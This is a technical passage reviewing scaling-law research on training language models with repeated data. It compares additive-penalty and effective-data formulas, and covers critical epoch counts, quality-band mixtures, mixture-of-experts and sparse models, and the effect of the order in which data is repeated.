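Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm before choosing a formula for it. They fitted the Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, used it to predict repeated runs as if every token were new, and subtracted the prediction from the actual loss. The difference grew with the number of extra epochs. It was greater for larger models and smaller corpora, which suggested adding one term to the Chinchilla law:

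L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens the same as new ones, and the fourth adds a penalty for the repetition. P is the only new constant. With one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula is the Chinchilla law.

Two longer versions make the penalty more flexible. The two-parameter version uses P·(R − 1)·(N/U)^κ, and the four-parameter version uses P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ. Here δ is an exponent unrelated to the δ of the geometric series. On FineWeb, the four-parameter fit gave δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, so doubling the number of extra epochs multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5.

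The next table applies these constants to a model of 246 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. It leaves out E and A/N^α, which don't change with the number of epochs. The last column shows the result of the effective-data formula with k = 7.75, the best fit to the same FineWeb runs.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum | Effective-data formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
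| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss up to about eight epochs. After that, each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than it removes from the data term, so the formula with the penalty predicts a rising loss. The effective-data formula predicts that the loss keeps falling.

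#### The sweep and the quality of fit

The FineWeb sweep used the Llama 2 architecture and covered models from 15 million to about 1 billion parameters, corpora from 50 million to 6 billion tokens and up to 16 epochs. The runs with repeated data covered only 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million tokens. Runs with larger models or corpora lasted a single epoch, so they can be used to fit the Chinchilla part of the law but not the penalty.

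Lovelace and colleagues repeated the sweep on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages. They also refitted all the formulas to 158 of the C4 runs from 2023, this time keeping runs of up to 64 epochs. The table gives R² on repeated runs only.

| Formula | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Effective data and effective parameters | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
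| Additive penalty, one parameter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Additive penalty, two parameters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Additive penalty, four parameters | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A single constant for overfitting improves the fit far more than the discount on parameters does. The C4 result is a fair test of the formula's shape because the formula was designed without those runs, but the constants were refitted.

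Chai and Xiong provide a more independent check. They trained on a different corpus with a different optimiser and no weight decay, then fitted both kinds of formula to 175 runs. The typical error was 3% for the formula with an added penalty and 13% for the one with effective data.

The fitted constants vary between set-ups, so a team can't take P from a paper and apply it to its own recipe. P was 0.023 on FineWeb and 0.022 on FineWeb-Edu, so better text made little difference, but it was only one-eighth as large, 0.0029, on the C4 runs. The C4 runs used dropout and made about 190 updates per pass over 100 million tokens, whereas the FineWeb runs made about 1,500. Both differences probably reduced overfitting. P also falls steeply as weight decay increases.

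The faster-than-linear growth in damage found on FineWeb also did not fully generalise to C4. In the C4 runs, the exponent was 1.04 for extra epochs, which is almost linear, and 0.80 for model size, which is less than linear.

### Training the models that each law recommends

A formula that closely fits past runs can still lead to poor training choices. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed a corpus and a compute budget, used each formula to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, and trained all the resulting models.

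| Corpus and compute | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M tokens, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Chinchilla | 280M | 12 | 25.31 |
| | Effective data and parameters | 500M | 7 | 23.91 |
| | Additive penalty | 700M | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500M tokens, 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Chinchilla | 390M | 8 | 18.95 |
| | Effective data and parameters | 550M | 6 | 18.65 |
| | Additive penalty | 700M | 5 | 18.48 |
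| 500M tokens, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Chinchilla | 700M | 10 | 20.44 |
| | Effective data and parameters | 950M | 7 | 19.34 |
| | Additive penalty | 2.2B | 3 | 17.73 |

The additive-penalty law led to the best model in all three comparisons, and each time that model was the largest and trained for the fewest epochs. In the middle setting, the law's margin over the effective-data formulas was only 0.17 points of perplexity. This was still larger than the difference between repeated runs of two of these models, which was 0.01 for one and 0.04 for the other.

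The last setting has the same corpus as the middle one and twice the compute. Under the Chinchilla law and the effective-data formulas, the extra compute produced worse models. Most of it went into a larger model, which overfits repeated text faster, yet both approaches also added epochs. Only the additive-penalty law, which enlarged the model and cut the epochs from five to three, produced a better model with the extra compute. That model was twice the size of the largest in the sweep, so using the law here required extrapolation.

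The law did less well when the same paper extrapolated it further, to larger budgets with the same weight decay. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the law gave an optimum of 3 billion parameters and two epochs, but the resulting perplexity of 23.13 was slightly worse than the 22.90 that the 700-million-parameter model had reached with half the compute. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, it gave an optimum of 5 billion parameters and two epochs, and that model's perplexity of 18.16 was worse than the 17.73 of the 2.2-billion-parameter model.

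The form of the penalty probably explains these failures. The penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs, so it is zero in a single-epoch run, however large the model is. The law therefore predicts that adding parameters always helps in such a run. But in the C4 experiments, models with more than 2 billion parameters did worse than smaller ones after one pass over 100 million tokens. As compute grows, the law's optimum shifts towards very large models and very few epochs, where the penalty is too small to limit model size.

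### More epochs or more parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded from their fit that a team with a fixed corpus should increase both parameters and epochs, but epochs faster. This follows from k = 15.4 and m = 5.3. Starting from the Chinchilla split for a single pass, extra parameters and extra epochs are at first equally useful. By the time both have grown about sixfold, adding parameters helps much less than training on more tokens with the same compute, so further compute should go to epochs.

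For the compute used to train the largest Galactica model, their formula recommends 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs, whereas Galactica used 120 billion and 4.25. They warned that they had fitted the constants to web text and that the optimum for a scientific corpus would probably differ.

Beyond a certain compute budget, Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend enlarging the model and reducing the number of epochs. They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who had fitted E, A, B, α and β to 54 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments on C4, and only k and m to their own runs. Muennighoff and colleagues had checked the Chinchilla constants by comparing the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, 70 billion parameters, with the 73 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. That check tests the balance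 between parameters and data but not the predicted loss.

The predicted losses were too low. The published constants give a loss of about 2.23 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs on 25 billion tokens, but the model finished at 2.376. The two studies used the same corpus but different tokenizers, preprocessing and code, any of which can change the loss.

On the 29 single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition, the borrowed constants gave an R² of only 0.711, while constants fitted to those runs gave 0.989. The discounts on repeats and parameters had been compensating for a poor baseline. They raised R² across all 182 runs by 0.346 with the borrowed constants, but by 0.070 with the new ones. m rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which removes the discount on parameters. Without that discount, the effective-data formula also leads to larger models and fewer epochs than the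 Chinchilla split.

This is strong evidence that the 2023 advice does not follow from the 2023 data. One result still seems to support the advice. In the two runs on 25 billion tokens, the 6.3-billion-parameter model beat the 8.7-billion-parameter one at equal compute.

The corrected baseline makes that result less surprising. Using the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the best model for a single pass at this compute has about 5.5 billion parameters, not 8.7 billion. Both models were larger than that, so the smaller one may have won simply because it was closer to the right size. The additive-penalty law doesn't settle the matter, because its one-parameter version predicts that the smaller model will win by 0.004 and its four-parameter version that the larger will win by 0.003. The measured difference was 0.017 in favour of the smaller model.

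Chai and Xiong reach a conclusion between these two. On their fitted loss surface, the best way to use more compute on a fixed corpus is to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving. This happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for 1 billion tokens. Within the range of their experiments, any compute beyond that point makes the model worse.

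However, the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the recommendation test still outperformed smaller models with 500 million tokens. The two teams used different optimisers, and Chai and Xiong note that their runs did not cover such large models on so little text. They agree that extra compute favours larger models and fewer epochs in that region.

The choice of rule has little practical effect below the point where loss stops improving. Chai and Xiong found that ignoring the effect of repetition leads to models up to a fifth smaller but raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. A team training on several billion tokens with a modest budget can follow either rule, but the rules will produce very different models if a team has far more compute than its corpus can use.

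### Letting the value of repetition vary

The effective-data formula uses one value of k for every model and corpus. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the formula but let k change:

k = K·(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens from the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, for up to 64 epochs. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, which matters because runs with heavily repeated data needed much stronger weight decay. The fit gave ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41, so repeated text loses its value sooner with larger models and with more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, k is about 19 for a 14-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Keeping k constant increased the prediction error by about 40%.

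Qin and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to train for four epochs applies only to models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter. They recommend more epochs for smaller models and fewer for larger ones. The 3-billion figure is an extrapolation, since it is five times the size of their largest model. They tested extrapolation within their range by fitting the formula to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicting the others. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. That is larger than most of the differences between epoch counts that a team would want to predict.

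Because the two exponents are almost equal, model size nearly cancels out of the formula, and k depends almost entirely on the size of the corpus. A tenfold larger corpus reduces k by a factor of about 2.6. Taken literally, this means that repeating a larger corpus helps less, and that larger and smaller models gain about equally from repeating the same corpus. The confidence interval for ρ runs from −0.71 to −0.15, so the cancellation may be accidental.

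Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, with repeated tokens holding their value better when each parameter has more training tokens. They think the difference comes from how the value is inferred. Qin and colleagues work backwards from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in effective data. They acknowledge that their value of a repeated token absorbs any error in the single-epoch fit and sometimes exceeds 1, which would make repeated text more valuable than new text. Chai and Xiong avoid this problem by reading the value directly from measured single-epoch losses. Tuned weight decay may also explain part of the difference, since Chai and Xiong used none.

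Letting k vary does not fix the main flaw of the effective-data formula, which is that its predicted loss never rises because a repeated token can add nothing but cannot do harm. This flaw matters less for Qin and colleagues' own runs, where strong weight decay reduces overfitting, than it would for a team using standard settings.

### Weighing repetition against quality

All these formulas compare repeated text with new text of the same kind. In practice, the alternative to a seventh pass over the best web pages is often a first pass over worse ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, developed a formula at ByteDance for that choice. They sorted 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text into six quality bands, from the best 5% to the worst 20%, and trained models on mixtures that repeated each band a different number of times. The formula adds up the information a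 model gains from every band q:

info = Σ f_q·U_q·log D·(1 − e^(−λR_q/log D))

U_q is the number of unique tokens from the band, R_q is the number of passes over them, and D is the total number of training tokens. The density f_q falls by about 60% from each band to the next, so a new token from the second-best band counts about 40% as much as one from the best. As in the effective-data formula, a band's contribution levels off with more passes. The rate λ grows with the logarithm of the model's compute per token, so larger models need fewer passes to learn what they can from a text. The predicted loss is 3.74·info^(−0.044).

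Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs, covering nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures. They then used it to predict the results of runs with other mixtures and with models of up to about 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. The average prediction error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

These errors are larger than they look, because the loss varies little. Doubling the information lowers it by only 3%. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to help discard bad mixtures but too low to choose among good ones. The loss also differs from the one in the other formulas, because Liu and colleagues calculated it from accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, not from predictions of held-out web text.

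The recommended mixtures involve far more repetition than four epochs. The best 5% of a 500-billion-token source is 25 billion tokens, and the next table converts the recommended shares into passes over that band.

| Model | 300 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 9 passes | 20 passes |
| 7 billion parameters | 7 passes | 16 passes |

The larger model should repeat the best text less and draw more on the bands below. Under the formula, with a trillion training tokens, the third band supplies 21% of the 7-billion-parameter model's text and less than 1% of the 1.2-billion-parameter model's. Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on one recommended mixture, and it reached a lower loss than the same model trained on their preset mixtures.

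Sixteen or 20 passes is well above the limit of about seven that the Olmo team set. The figures are not directly comparable with the results for whole-corpus repetition, because here the best band is only part of the training text and the rest is new or repeated much less. They are also at or beyond the limit of the fitted data, in which the most repetitive mixture used the best band about 16 times. In the formula, a band's contribution can only grow with more passes, so a twentieth pass counts as slightly useful even if it harms the model.

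## How model size, corpus size and kind of text change the limit

The fitted formulas disagree about how long repeated text stays useful, partly because most teams inferred the value of a repeat from a curve fitted to all their runs. Chai and Xiong instead measured it by training comparison runs. They used five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters and seven training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. For each combination, they trained one model on fresh Common Crawl text and four others on the same number of tokens in 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs, for a total of 175 runs. They also trained models for one epoch on very small corpora, to give the repeated runs with the least unique text a baseline trained on the same data.

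### The value of a repeated token

For each repeated run, Chai and Xiong looked up how much fresh text a model of the same size would need, in a single pass, to reach the same loss. They call this amount U_eq and define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

The numerator is the amount of fresh text that the extra passes replaced, and the denominator is the number of repeated tokens. η is 1 if a repeated token is as good as a fresh one, 0 if it does not help, and negative if the model ends up worse than after a single pass. The earlier figure of 0.59 is η for a one-billion-parameter model after four epochs on 1 billion tokens, where U_eq was about 2.77 billion.

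The second epoch was almost as good as new text in every setting, with values from 0.87 to 1.02. The team also trained a 59-million-parameter model on corpora of twice the size, which allows a direct check. A second pass over 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens gave 98%, 95% and 100%, respectively, of the improvement from doubling the corpus.

How quickly later epochs lost value depended on the training length. With 5 training tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 at two epochs to zero or below at eight. With 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65. Model size mattered much less. At eight or more epochs, η differed by at most 0.10 across the five sizes.

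Because η is an average over all the repeated tokens, it overstates the value of the last epoch. After two epochs, the one-billion-parameter model had the equivalent of 1.94 billion fresh tokens, and after four it had 2.77 billion. The third and fourth epochs therefore added 0.83 billion for 2 billion repeated tokens, or about 0.4 fresh tokens per repeated token.

Even measured values of η are imprecise on large corpora. The 59-million-parameter model trained twice on 25 billion tokens had an η of 0.85, but changing its loss by 0.002 bits per byte could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Chai and Xiong treat loss differences below 0.002 bits per byte as noise.

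### The cost compared with fresh text

The value of a repeat tells a team with no more text whether to continue. The cost of repetition is the extra loss compared with the fresh-data baseline. Chai and Xiong found that one variable predicts this cost across all the sizes and training lengths in their grid:

z = (R − 1) · N_total / U

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte

N_total counts every parameter, while N leaves out the embeddings, the table of vectors that represents the vocabulary. The distinction matters for small models, since embeddings made up 53% of the parameters in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues use in their penalty. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the extra epochs, doubling the model size or halving the corpus roughly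 doubles the penalty for repeating data.

For a model with 250 million parameters (300 million with embeddings) trained for five epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, z is 4 × 0.3 / 1 = 1.2, and the formula gives a penalty of about 0.025 bits per byte. Five epochs on 2 billion tokens would give a z of 0.6 and a penalty of about 0.012 bits per byte.

The formula fits the grid well, with an R² of 0.96 over the 113 repeated runs whose penalty was large enough to measure. In other settings, its constants are less reliable than the direction of the effect. For the one-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs, z is about 3 and the formula gives a penalty above 0.06, but the measured penalty was 0.024. That model came from a separate set of runs with different training settings and slightly fewer tokens per parameter than the grid covers. When Chai and Xiong fitted the same formula to another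 set of runs, the exponent dropped to 0.88 and they needed an extra correction for model size.

### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. It follows

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

and barely depends on model size. It is about four to five epochs for runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, seven to eight at 100 and ten to twelve at 300. In the worked example, five epochs over 1 billion tokens give 20 training tokens per parameter, so the critical count is about 5.5 and the run stops just short of it.

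D includes repeated tokens, so the limit changes as training gets longer. For the 250-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, the number of epochs reaches the critical count at about 5.7.

The limit rises with D/N, the number of unique tokens per parameter, because the penalty for repeating text falls almost in proportion as D/N grows. The gain from fresh text falls much more slowly as the corpus grows, with an exponent of 0.188. On a long run with plenty of text, a repeated token therefore loses less of the benefit a new one would have brought.

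At the critical count, a repeated token is still worth half a fresh one, so it is better to keep training when there is no more text. In a separate experiment on 1 billion tokens, a model with about 250 million parameters reached its lowest loss at 7.9 epochs, about two epochs after the critical count.

### Why studies disagree about larger models

Published answers conflict on whether a larger model should train for fewer epochs, because studies hold different things fixed as the model grows: the corpus, the unique tokens per parameter, or the training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong ran all three designs.

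In the first, eight models with 14 million to 2 billion parameters were trained on the same 1 billion tokens, with a separate run for each number of epochs. The table gives held-out loss in bits per byte for six of the models.

| Parameters | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59M | 1.134 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.044 | 1.040 | No rise by 64 |
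| 127M | 1.106 | 1.032 | 1.018 | 1.015 | 1.019 | 15.3 |
| 252M | 1.084 | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.028 | 7.9 |
| 511M | 1.095 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.025 | 1.087 | 5.8 |
| 1B | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 | 4.1 |
| 2B | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 | 3.6 |

The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to under 4 as the model grows sixteenfold, and loss rises much more with further training. After 32 epochs, the 2-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 14-million-parameter model had after one epoch (1.203). But the second epoch helped larger models more, lowering loss by about 0.065 bits per byte at 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.031 at 14 million.

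The second design gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. Across seven sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the best number of epochs on Common Crawl text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code from GitHub it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5.

The third design fixed the training tokens at 20 per parameter and drew half of them from a subset that the model saw eight times. This raised the loss relative to training on fresh data, but by less in larger models. From 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the increase shrank from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte on web text and from 0.034 to 0.027 on code.

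All three trends follow from z. With a fixed corpus, z grows with model size. In the other two designs, z changes only through the embeddings, whose share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. In the third design, the ratio of total to non-embedding parameters fell from 1.71 to 1.08. This ratio cannot go below 1, so if this explanation is right, the advantage of larger models should almost vanish above a few billion parameters.

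Smaller models also tolerate more repeats when a special-purpose source is mixed into ordinary web text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) used a fixed source of 100 million tokens that supplied 80% of the training text, so more repeats also meant a longer run. On mathematical text, 16 repeats beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, eight repeats gave a loss 0.52 lower than 16 with half the compute, and the result held in all twelve paired runs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found the same pattern in French, Swahili, German and mathematical text.

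Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that larger models did best with fewer repeats when the amount of training data was fixed. When training tokens and the repeated source both grew with the model, the best number of repeats rose slightly. They therefore advise developers to tune the number of repeats on a small model that has the same number of training tokens per parameter as the large one.

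That advice fails if the scarce source cannot grow. Wang and Kanamori took the best repeat count for an 80-million-parameter model and used it at 520 million. The loss rose by 0.85 on medical papers and 2.49 on court decisions, and the second increase multiplies perplexity by about 12. They propose instead to train three small models at many repeat counts, fit how the loss at each count changes with model size, and test only the three most promising counts on the large model. In both subjects, these three included the best count at 520 million parameters. They estimate that this takes about a third of the compute needed to test all seven counts at that size.

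The best counts they found at 520 million parameters were 8 and 12. Chai and Xiong's rule for a fixed corpus would give about two for so little unique text. The fresh web text in the mixture probably explains part of the gap, but the two teams also used different training recipes.

### Splitting compute on a fixed corpus

Chai and Xiong calculated from their formula that the best split of compute between parameters and epochs gives 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for fresh text in the same set-up. A repeated token improves the model less than a new one, so the best split uses more of the compute for parameters.

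Because this ratio is nearly constant, model size and epochs have to grow together. For 1 billion unique tokens and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, the split is roughly 140 million parameters and three epochs. Quadrupling the compute about doubles both, giving the earlier optimum of 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, very close to the critical epoch count of 5.5.

This advice falls between the two earlier laws, but Chai and Xiong's own runs support Lovelace and colleagues, who prefer larger models and fewer epochs once compute is plentiful. The 2-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss in the table above, 0.964, after four epochs, using about five times the compute of the supposed optimum. The 252-million-parameter model never got below 0.999. The stopping point at 297 million parameters therefore holds only within the grid, which has no model above 361 million parameters and no run with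 fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter. When the team grouped the runs on 1 billion tokens by compute, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.70, faster than the square root the grid suggested.

### Code, prose and filtered text

Some kinds of text tolerate repetition better than others. Chai and Xiong trained a separate 59-million-parameter model on each of seven sources, using 200 million unique tokens per source, and tested each model on held-out text from the same source. The held-out loss improved on every source through at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

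The rise was larger for sources with lower unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are when context is ignored. Code scores low because a few symbols and keywords recur often. The correlation across the seven sources was −0.89. Ranking the sources by how well their files compress, which does not depend on the tokenizer, gave the same order. In the runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, twelve epochs on web text beat one epoch at every model size, but on code they were worse by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

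Li and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text up to seven times within web text, and the sources with lower held-out loss benefited from more repeats (the correlation between the loss and the best repeat count was −0.94). Mathematics did best with about five repeats, and the other three sources with fewer.

Held-out loss depends on how well the model predicts a token from its context, which unigram entropy leaves out. The studies also measured different outcomes, as Chai and Xiong correlated entropy with the size of the rise after the minimum, while Li and colleagues correlated loss with the position of the minimum. The −0.94 comes from only four subjects, each counted many times at different model sizes and proportions. Neither correlation is a safe rule for a new source, though code did worse than some other text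 in both studies.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained an 80-million-parameter model on a general mixture that included code. Going from one epoch to 32 at equal compute raised the average loss over eleven held-out sets from 4.81 to 5.48. Loss on the code set rose three times as much, from 4.65 to 6.68. But when the team trained each model on a single source, the curves for web text, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia looked nearly alike.

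Jha and colleagues compared raw Common Crawl text with a strictly filtered version that had 97.6% of the tokens removed. At the same number of epochs, models trained on the filtered text were better. But a single pass over the raw text beat 32 passes over the filtered text, so filtering more heavily and repeating the remaining text more often can make models worse. They expect that looser filtering with moderate repetition would beat both extremes.

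### The order of the repeats

The order in which a model reads repeated data can greatly change its loss, even when the model, corpus and number of epochs stay the same. Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, split into blocks called shards, in three different orders. In the usual order, the model reads the whole corpus before starting again. Reshuffling the shards before each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Reading each shard several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

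That penalty is larger than for most of the repeated runs in the table above, and it did not show up in the usual warning sign for overfitting, the gap between loss on held-out text and loss on training text. At 511 million parameters and eight epochs, the gap was 0.10 bits per byte in the usual order and only 0.005 when the model read each shard eight times in a row. This is plausibly because the model had forgotten the wording of the early shards by the end of the run, so it did about equally badly on old and new text. A team that checked only the gap would mistake the worse model for the better one.

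### How far these results carry

Chai and Xiong's largest model has 2 billion parameters, far fewer than production models, and they trained without weight decay or dropout. Weight decay lowers the penalty for repetition, so a team that uses it should expect a later limit than these formulas give.

Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, made less difference. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens with both Muon, their default, and the more common AdamW. A single pass gave a loss of 1.113 with Muon and 1.153 with AdamW. Sixteen epochs on a sixteenth of the text gave almost the same loss with either, 1.280 with Muon and 1.283 with AdamW.

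A loss formula fitted to runs on at least 1 billion unique tokens gave wrong predictions for much smaller corpora. It was applied to models of 45 million and 185 million parameters trained on 50 million and 206 million tokens, and predicted that 12 epochs would beat one epoch in both cases. In the actual runs, 12 epochs were worse by 0.06 to 0.59 bits per byte, depending on the model and the source.

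### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model activates only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so N could be either its total or its active parameter count. Jha and colleagues tested which count governs overfitting. They trained ordinary (dense) and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion total parameters. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, divided into between one and 1,024 epochs.

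The mixture-of-experts models were better on fresh text but much worse on heavily repeated text. The table compares two models with the same number of active parameters, with results averaged over five random starting points.

| Model | Total parameters | Training loss, 1 epoch | Training loss, 32 epochs | Held-out loss, 1 epoch | Held-out loss, 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82M | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
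| Mixture of experts, 4 of 64 active | 244M | 4.26 | 3.17 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

Repeating the data began to hurt mixture-of-experts models at about four epochs and dense models at about eight. The mixture-of-experts models outperformed the dense ones up to 16 epochs but no longer did so by 32.

Total parameters explain this better than active ones. The curve of the dense 200-million-parameter model fell between those of two mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million parameters in total, although each had only 80 million active. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' result for T5 that the damage follows the number of parameters, not the amount of computation. It also fits Chai and Xiong's variable z, which is three times as large for the mixture-of-experts model in the table as for the dense one.

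Jha and colleagues suspected the cause was that the router, which chooses the experts for each token, settles early, so that each expert repeatedly sees the same small share of the corpus. With four of 64 experts active, an expert handles on average one token in 16. The router did settle early. Its choices were close to random at the first checkpoint, but by the second, a tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next. By the end, more than 95% did.

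A fixed router does not seem to be enough to cause the damage, though. Dropout greatly reduced the overfitting and made the model less dependent on single experts, but left the routing just as fixed. Without dropout, removing one expert from a 128-expert model hurt 2.3 times as much after 32 epochs as after one, compared with 1.1 times for a 16-expert model. The team concluded that the problem lies more in what each expert learns than in which tokens it receives.

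These models were weak. A held-out loss of 4.81 is a perplexity of about 120, and their scores on multiple-choice tests stayed near chance. Judging by the paper's step counts, the smallest models spent about half of training in warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising. The ranking of the two designs is clear, but they may cross at a different epoch in a well-trained model.

Larger models tolerated repetition better when they had more text. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion total parameters on 68 billion unique tokens for 1.7 to 8.3 epochs. Mixture-of-experts models with about 20% of their parameters active beat a dense model with the same total parameters, compute and unique text.

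In a second comparison, which held compute equal, two epochs sometimes matched a single pass over twice as much text, but not at the best share of active parameters. More than two epochs always made the 7-billion-parameter models worse. These models had about 10 unique tokens per total parameter. The 244-million-parameter model in the table collapsed much more severely because it had only 0.2 unique tokens per parameter at 32 epochs.

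### Models with most weights set to zero

Setting individual weights to zero has the opposite effect on repetition. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used dynamic sparse training, which keeps a fixed share of the weights at zero at every step. At intervals, the method sets the smallest non-zero weights to zero and activates the same number of others at random. They trained 500 models on C4, with 15 million to 960 million non-zero parameters and between 0% and 93.75% of the weights at zero. Each model trained for up to 16 epochs on 520 million, 1.3 billion or 2.6 billion tokens.

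They fitted the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues and let the constant k, which sets how quickly repeats lose their value, depend on the share of weights set to zero. It rose from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 for models with half their weights at zero. The appendix lists k and the matching constant for parameters in reverse order, but the 6.9 can be reproduced only if k is 4.4 for dense models. With these values, 16 epochs on the same text are equivalent to 5.3 epochs of new text for a dense model and 7.1 for a half-sparse one. At four epochs the difference is small, 3.2 against 3.4.

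Sparsity changes the best way to spend compute. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10²⁰ operations, the best dense model has about 2 billion parameters and trains for eight epochs, while the best half-sparse model has 1 billion non-zero parameters and trains for 12. For dense models, Wu and colleagues agree with Lovelace and colleagues that extra compute should go to a larger model before more epochs.

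The number of stored parameters partly reconciles this with the mixture-of-experts result. Adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed gives a model more trained weights in which to store its text, whereas dynamic sparse training changes which weights are non-zero but not how many. This explains why sparse models need not overfit more, but not why they overfit less. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeated data loses value more slowly when updates are spread over more weights, but say they have no theory for it.

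According to their formula, a model with about 60% of its weights at zero can match the best dense model on 1.3 billion tokens with an eighth of the compute. This saving counts only operations on non-zero weights, and current hardware seldom skips the zeros efficiently enough to achieve it. The formula is an effective-data law, so it cannot predict a rising loss and may underestimate the loss of long runs. They also extrapolated it to corpora of 130 billion tokens and dense models of 320 billion parameters, more than 40 times the size of any model they trained.

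## Experiments that repeat only part of the data

Most developers repeat only part of their training text, by accident or on purpose. Some researchers have measured how much repeating a small subset harms the prediction of ordinary text, and found serious damage at about 100 passes. Others have looked for the number of passes over a scarce source that best improves prediction of that same source, and found gains up to about 20. Much of the difference between these numbers comes from the share of the training text that the repeats take up.

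### A small subset seen many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained autoregressive language models with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, as reported in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new text, mostly filtered web pages and books, and 10% were copies from a small random subset. The team kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset and how often it was repeated. A run could contain a billion tokens seen 10 times, 100 million tokens seen 100 times or 10 million tokens seen 1,000 times. Every run therefore used the same compute, with the same share going to repeats. The team compared the models by their loss on held-out text.

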